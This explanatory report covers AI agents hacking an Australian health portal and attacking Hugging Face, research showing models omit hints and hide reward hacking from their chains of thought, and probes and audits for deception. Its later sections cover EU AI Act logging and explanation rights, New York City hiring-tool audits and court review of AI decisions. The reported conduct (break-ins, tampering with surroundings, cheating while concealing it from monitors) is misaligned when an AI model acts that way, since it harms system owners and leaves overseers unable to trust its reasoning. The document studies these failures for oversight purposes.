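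Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that a government investigation would also examine why Australia's own systems had failed to detect the break-in. That failure may matter more than the delay for the next case. Hugging Face detected its intruders and shut them out within about two days, without needing to know who they were.

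The minister in charge of Services Australia asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer, better-protected government site. The government also set up a taskforce to review how it handles such incidents. Information Age reports that the case has strengthened the government's plans for an AI safety law in 2027.

### How far to believe a chain of thought

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known test of whether models write down their real reasons. The researchers gave models each multiple-choice question twice, with and without a hint. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer C, or hidden data that listed C as correct. If a model answered B without the hint and C with it, the hint had probably changed its answer. The researchers then checked whether the chain of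 thought mentioned the hint, and adjusted the results for answers that would have changed by chance.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left it out were usually longer than the ones that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. Often the model argued for C as if it had worked out the answer by itself.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks with a built-in way to cheat. The models learned to cheat on more than 99% of the questions. In five of the six versions, they mentioned the cheat in their chains of thought less than 2% of the time, so an investigator who trusted those chains of thought would have missed nearly all of the cheating.

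These hints were easy to use, however, and a model can pick up "the answer is C" without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argued that a chain of thought is more reliable when the model needs it to complete the task. When they replaced the simple hints with ones that required several steps of calculation, the models nearly always wrote out those steps, so a reader could see that they had used the hint. METR got similar results that year when it repeated Anthropic's test with harder hints.

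That strengthens the evidence from Hugging Face. The agents there worked for days on problems with many steps, and they could hardly have planned an attack without writing some of it down. But a chain of thought may still leave out motives that require no reasoning and causes that go back to training. OpenAI suspects that the research model tampered with its surroundings because training had rewarded this. If so, no agent needed to write that reason down to act on it.

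Models can also differ in monitorability, which is how well someone reading a model's chain of thought can tell what it is doing, such as whether it is cheating. In December 2025, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that models were generally more monitorable when they reasoned for longer, and that training by reward at its current scale had not reduced monitorability much. But in September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released that month. If this continues, investigators may learn much less from future transcripts than Wijk and colleagues learned from these 1,300.

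Developers can make the problem worse by penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its chain of thought revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

Tomek Korbak and colleagues, more than forty researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argued in July 2025 that chains of thought are worth preserving despite these flaws. They asked developers to measure monitorability in each new model and to consider it when choosing a training method. Preserving chains of thought seems worthwhile for investigations too, because they can suggest where to look, and investigators can then check tool calls, server logs and counts across many agents. A chain of thought that doesn't mention cheating is weak evidence of innocence, because the model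 may have cheated anyway.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to avoid relying on what a model writes by studying the numbers it computes while it works. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the answer while another worked out that its last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it gave a plausible explanation that didn't match what it had done, describing the method children learn at school of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the one.

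This kind of tracing is too slow for an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Anthropic said tracing gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of only tens of words. A single agent's transcript could run to millions of tokens.

A probe is much faster. It is a simple formula, trained on labelled examples, that looks for a pattern in the model's internal numbers. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) built one to detect deception in Llama 3.3, an open model. In their tests, it caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive answers when the threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary answers.

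That might still produce too many false alarms for an investigation. Suppose agents take a million steps, 1,000 of them deceptive, and a probe catches 950 of those. If it also flags 1% of the other 999,000 steps, investigators get about 10,900 flags, of which fewer than one in eleven is correct. They could use the flags to decide which passages to read first, but a flag alone wouldn't prove that an agent had deceived anyone. A probe can also respond to the wrong thing, such as text about deception.

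Access to a model's internals and training data may help more than any single method. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Because the successful teams also searched the training data, the experiment doesn't show how much interpretability contributed to their success.

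At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues had even less access to the research model than the fourth team had, since they couldn't question it. But OpenAI kept the locked model and the transcripts, and for now only OpenAI can grant access to them. Someone with both could run the saved text through the model again and measure its internal state at the moment an agent decided to join the attack. This might let them test whether the agents' stated interest in the scorer matched what was happening inside the model.

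## What the EU AI Act requires to be logged and explained

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires companies to keep certain records about "high-risk" AI systems and specifies who may see them. This leaves companies less choice than OpenAI had when it decided which transcripts the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could read. One annex lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, welfare and policing. Another covers AI used as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices.

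Suppose a software company sells a program that scores job applications from 0 to 100. An employer uses it on 400 applications for one job, and the recruiter reads only the 40 with the highest scores. One applicant wrote her employment dates in an unusual format, which the program misread as a four-year gap, so it gave her 52 points. She needed 71 for the recruiter to read her application.

### From the provider's files to the recruiter

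Before selling the program, the provider has to write technical documentation covering the design, the training data, the tests and the known risks (Article 11). The documentation is for the authorities, and neither the employer nor the applicant has a right to read it. No outsider has to read it before the sale, because the provider certifies its own program. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems such as face recognition may need an outside assessor.

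The provider must also give the employer instructions (Article 13) that cover what the program is for, how accurate it is, when it may fail, and how to collect and interpret its logs. The provider has to enter the program in a public EU database with the instructions attached, so the applicant could read them too. She would first have to learn the program's name, because the database doesn't list the private employers that use it. The instructions might include a warning that the program misreads some date formats, but they can't show that it misread hers.

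Under Article 14, the provider must design the program so that a person can understand its limits and overrule it. National Law Review says that this oversight must be substantive and that the person responsible must be able to assess the output critically. But this recruiter can overrule only the scores she sees, and she never opens the other 360 applications. At five minutes each, reading them all would take 30 hours, while reading a random sample of 36 would take three. If the date fault affected 18 of the 360 applicants, the sample would have about an 85% chance of including at least one of them. If it affected only one, the chance would be 10%.

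Article 14 doesn't require anyone to record what the recruiter looked at or decided. An employer accused of approving scores automatically could therefore face the same kind of dispute as Uber, with no record to settle it.

### What the logs must contain

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and major changes, to the provider's monitoring after the sale, and to the deployer's monitoring. These purposes don't include helping a person contest a decision. A provider could plausibly comply by logging error messages and software versions without saving the dates the program read from each application. The applicant would need those dates, her score, the cut-off and the version of the program that scored her to prove the mistake.

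The Act is much more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

For everything else, companies were waiting for technical standards to define which events are relevant. A provider that follows an EU-recognised standard is legally presumed to comply. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight, and the international body ISO has been working on another for AI logs. The EU's standards were still late when lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026. Without a standard, two providers can log quite different things and both believe they comply.

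Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless another law says otherwise (RGPD's *Article 26* gives the deployer's duty in full). Banks keep theirs with the records that financial law already requires. Six months is short for a dispute. CK, the Austrian who was refused a phone contract, waited more than five years for a ruling on her explanation. If the employer rejects the applicant on 10 January 2028 and she finds a lawyer in late July, the log may already have been deleted. Keeping logs longer raises a privacy concern, however, because the log contains personal data about all 400 applicants.

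If the program runs on the provider's servers, the employer may have no log. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, most mid-sized companies have retention policies, but they often can't prove that these policies cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### What the rejected applicant learns

An employer that uses a high-risk AI system to help decide about job applicants must tell them so. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a rejected applicant is entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it applies even if a person made the final decision.

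An opinion piece for AlgoSoc argues that the right to explanation in Article 86 may have little practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

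In this example, whether the explanation helps the applicant depends on what the employer counts as a main element. If the employer mentions a four-year gap in employment, she can send the correct dates the same day. If it says that the program compared her experience with the job description and ranked others higher, she can't check anything. Article 86 doesn't expressly entitle her to the score, the cut-off or the program's reading of her dates, though she can request her personal data under the GDPR.

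It also doesn't oblige the employer to reconsider her application. She can complain to a market surveillance authority, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains, but that authority enforces the Act and doesn't decide who should have been interviewed. To challenge the rejection itself, she would need another law, such as an anti-discrimination law. An equality body investigating discrimination can obtain the provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority.

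| Record | Who may read it under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Provider and authorities |
| Logs | Whoever controls them, and authorities on request |
| Instructions | Employer, authorities and the public |
| Explanation | The applicant who asks for it |

### Exceptions for the police

Fewer people can see the records on police systems. Their entries go into a non-public part of the EU database, and their instructions stay unpublished. If a police or immigration authority builds its own system, the documentation remains on its premises, where the supervising authority can consult it. Deployers normally have to report risks and serious incidents, but according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, this duty doesn't cover sensitive operational data held by law enforcement. EU or national law can also restrict the duty to tell people about a system and their right to an explanation.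 The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for defence or national security.

Some secrecy makes sense during an investigation, because a suspect who learns that his face is on a watchlist may flee. Secrecy is much harder to justify once the police have stopped the wrong man. The face recognition system's log would then hold the image that produced the false match and the names of the officers who verified it. The man they stopped has the best reason to read that log, but he may have to go to court to get it.

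Other systems built for the listed uses can avoid the high-risk rules if their provider concludes that they aren't high-risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. The hiring program couldn't qualify for this exemption, because it profiles people. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the European Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement for exempted systems, but lawmakers refused. They did remove the provider's short summary of its reasons from the database entry. Authorities, but not the public, can still ask for the full assessment.

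### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The duties for high-risk AI were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. A week earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws, and the amendment moved machinery into the same group.

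The amendment postpones the chapter on high-risk systems but not Article 86, which is in a later chapter. Formally, people have therefore had a right to an explanation since August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027, so a company could argue that nobody can use the right yet. The duty to tell applicants about the system has also been postponed to 2027, and people who don't know a system was used are unlikely to ask for an explanation.

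Lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay. The standards weren't ready, and many countries hadn't set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. A company that designed its logs in 2026 might have had to redesign them a year later to match a standard. But in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency.

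The best argument against the delay is that it gives companies 16 more months to put high-risk systems on the market that may never have to comply. The Act applies to a system that was on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and this exemption covers every later copy of the same model. If the hiring program goes on sale in November 2027 and its design stays the same, its provider may never have to document it or make it keep logs. However, older systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

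Most software needs changes eventually, and retraining the hiring program on new applications might count as a significant change. If it does, many products will eventually lose the exemption. The exemption also gives providers a reason to delay changes, including fixes for faults.

Lawmakers could have specified some duties without waiting for a standard. The Act's list of what face recognition logs must contain is precise enough for an engineer to follow today. A similar list for hiring could have included the data the program read, the score and the reviewer's name.

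### What auditors can find at each level of access

An authority or auditor may be able to find a fault that the applicant can't, depending on what the provider lets it see.

| Access | What an auditor could learn about the hiring program |
|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether changing one fact in an application changes the score |
| Logs | How the program scored real applicants, and how often recruiters overruled it |
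| Documentation | What data the program learned from, and which faults the provider already knew about |
| Model weights | Which changes to an application would move the score most, and which parts of the model cause this |

An auditor who can only query the system could find the fault in a minute by submitting the same application with two date formats, but only if she thought to test date formats. An application with 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion possible combinations, and a million queries would cover about 0.1% of them.

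*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only send queries can't study a system's components separately, may get misleading results, and learn little about how to repair the faults they find. Auditors with the weights can calculate which changes to an input would affect the output most, instead of guessing. They can also retrain a copy of the model to see whether it has abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. Documentation and internal test results help auditors decide where to look.

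Developers object that every additional person with access to the weights makes theft more likely, and that rivals could copy the product. Casper and colleagues answer that a developer can let auditors run their tests through a restricted connection or on its own premises, without giving them a copy of the weights. The auditors would work under the kind of confidentiality rules that financial auditors already follow.

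This answer works well for the hiring program, which would be valuable to a competitor but isn't dangerous. Theft of the most capable models is a greater risk because thieves could remove the safeguards, so stricter conditions make sense there. But the conditions that most limited OpenAI's outside investigators, such as the restricted range of dates, had little to do with theft.

Even a cooperative provider may not have the weights. Many hiring programs run on another company's general-purpose model, which the provider may only be able to query. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply.

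EU authorities can see the documentation and the training data. They can demand the source code only if they need it and other checks have failed or proved insufficient. If one company makes both the hiring program and the model it runs on, the EU's AI Office supervises the program. Under the 2026 amendment, the office can enter the company's premises, copy its records, appoint outside auditors and order the company to preserve data. Such an order could preserve the applicant's log if it came within six months.

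To test for bias, a provider may need sensitive data such as applicants' ethnic origin or health. The amended Act allows this under strict conditions. Among them, no other party may access the data, and the provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. These conditions protect applicants' privacy, but they could prevent an outside auditor from repeating the provider's test.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

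New York City has regulated hiring software since July 2023, when it began enforcing Local Law 144. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The audit compares groups by sex and by race or ethnicity, using

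impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group.

If the program selects 12% of men and 9% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Federal guidelines treat a ratio under 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer can publish 0.75 and continue to use the program, though someone might sue it under discrimination law. The audit wouldn't reveal one applicant's misread dates unless people from a particular group often used that date format.

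Audit results would be useful if employers published them. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that a search of 391 employers' websites had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates under New York City's Local Law 144. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does so. Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad impact ratio, because a rejected candidate could use it in court.

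The city also didn't look very hard for violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

A candidate who receives no notice doesn't know that a program scored her, so she doesn't know to complain. The low number of complaints is therefore no evidence that the tools work well. The EU requirement that employers inform applicants could fail for the same reason if authorities wait for complaints before checking employers.

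Illinois will require annual audits of large AI developers from 2028. The audits may reveal more about the models that hiring companies build on, but the requirement doesn't apply to employers who use those models to reject applicants.

### Registers without a right to challenge

Canada's federal government published its first register of AI systems in November 2025, with about 400 entries. The register lists which department uses each system and for what purpose. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that describes the register as making AI use visible but not contestable.

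They suggest four questions for judging a rule or register of this kind: who is affected, what harm does the government track, where can a person complain, and who has the authority to correct the harm? A register can cover the first two and still be of little use to someone who has received a wrong decision. It is more useful to a journalist or researcher looking for systems to investigate. Amsterdam's register, for example, showed outsiders which 15 facts the city's welfare model used.

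US governments have also been more consistent about keeping inventories of AI systems than about telling people when AI is involved in decisions. Federal agencies have had to list their AI systems since 2020. In 2024, new guidance also required them to notify people, let them opt out, and provide human review and appeals. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the inventories and appeals but dropped the notice and the opt-out. People can therefore appeal a decision, but they have no assurance of learning that AI played a part in it. North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people AI may affect, but the document containing this instruction states that it creates no enforceable right.

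### Should courts defer to an audit?

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), the law professor Nicholas Caputo proposes a way for US courts to review government decisions made with AI. He doubts that asking an agency to explain an AI system's output in ordinary language would help, because the agency could give a convincing explanation that doesn't match what the system did. Judges also can't evaluate a complex model themselves, so he would have them check whether the agency had properly audited it.

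The agency would first compile a "Model and System Dossier" recording what the system does, where its data come from, how well it performs for different groups, how the agency tested and monitors it, and who is responsible for it. The dossier would also list every change to the system and anything the vendor refuses to disclose. If an update significantly altered the results, for example by raising the share of disability claims refused, the agency would have to announce and explain the update, and sometimes follow the procedure for changing a rule.

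If the agency met the audit standards and an independent body confirmed this, a court would presume that the technical side of the decision was reasonable. A claimant could still win by pointing to a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed, but not just by saying that nobody should trust AI. If the vendor claimed a trade secret, a court could let the claimant's experts see the material under a confidentiality order. Neither Loomis nor his lawyers got such access to COMPAS.

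No court has adopted the proposal, so the best available test is to apply it to past cases. The proposal might have exposed robodebt early, because a dossier would have had to include the government's own 2014 finding that averaging nearly always gave the wrong amount, and every claimant could have quoted that finding.

Horizon is a more worrying comparison, because English courts presumed that it worked. Under Caputo's proposal, the agency has to earn the presumption, and the files on known faults should be in the record. But a claimant still has to find the flaw that affected her, and an audit may reveal little about individual cases. A court should therefore apply the presumption to the system, not to the accuracy of one person's file.

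The proposal also depends on who does the audit. Caputo accepts that an agency's own staff aren't independent enough and wants outside bodies, such as the Government Accountability Office, to check their work. These bodies would need more technical staff. An auditor who mainly reads what the agency has written could be misled, as Australia's Ombudsman was over robodebt.

Caputo expects the cost of oversight to grow more slowly than the complexity of the systems, because one audit can cover millions of decisions. If it grows just as fast, he says, his plan will fail and the dossier will only add paperwork.
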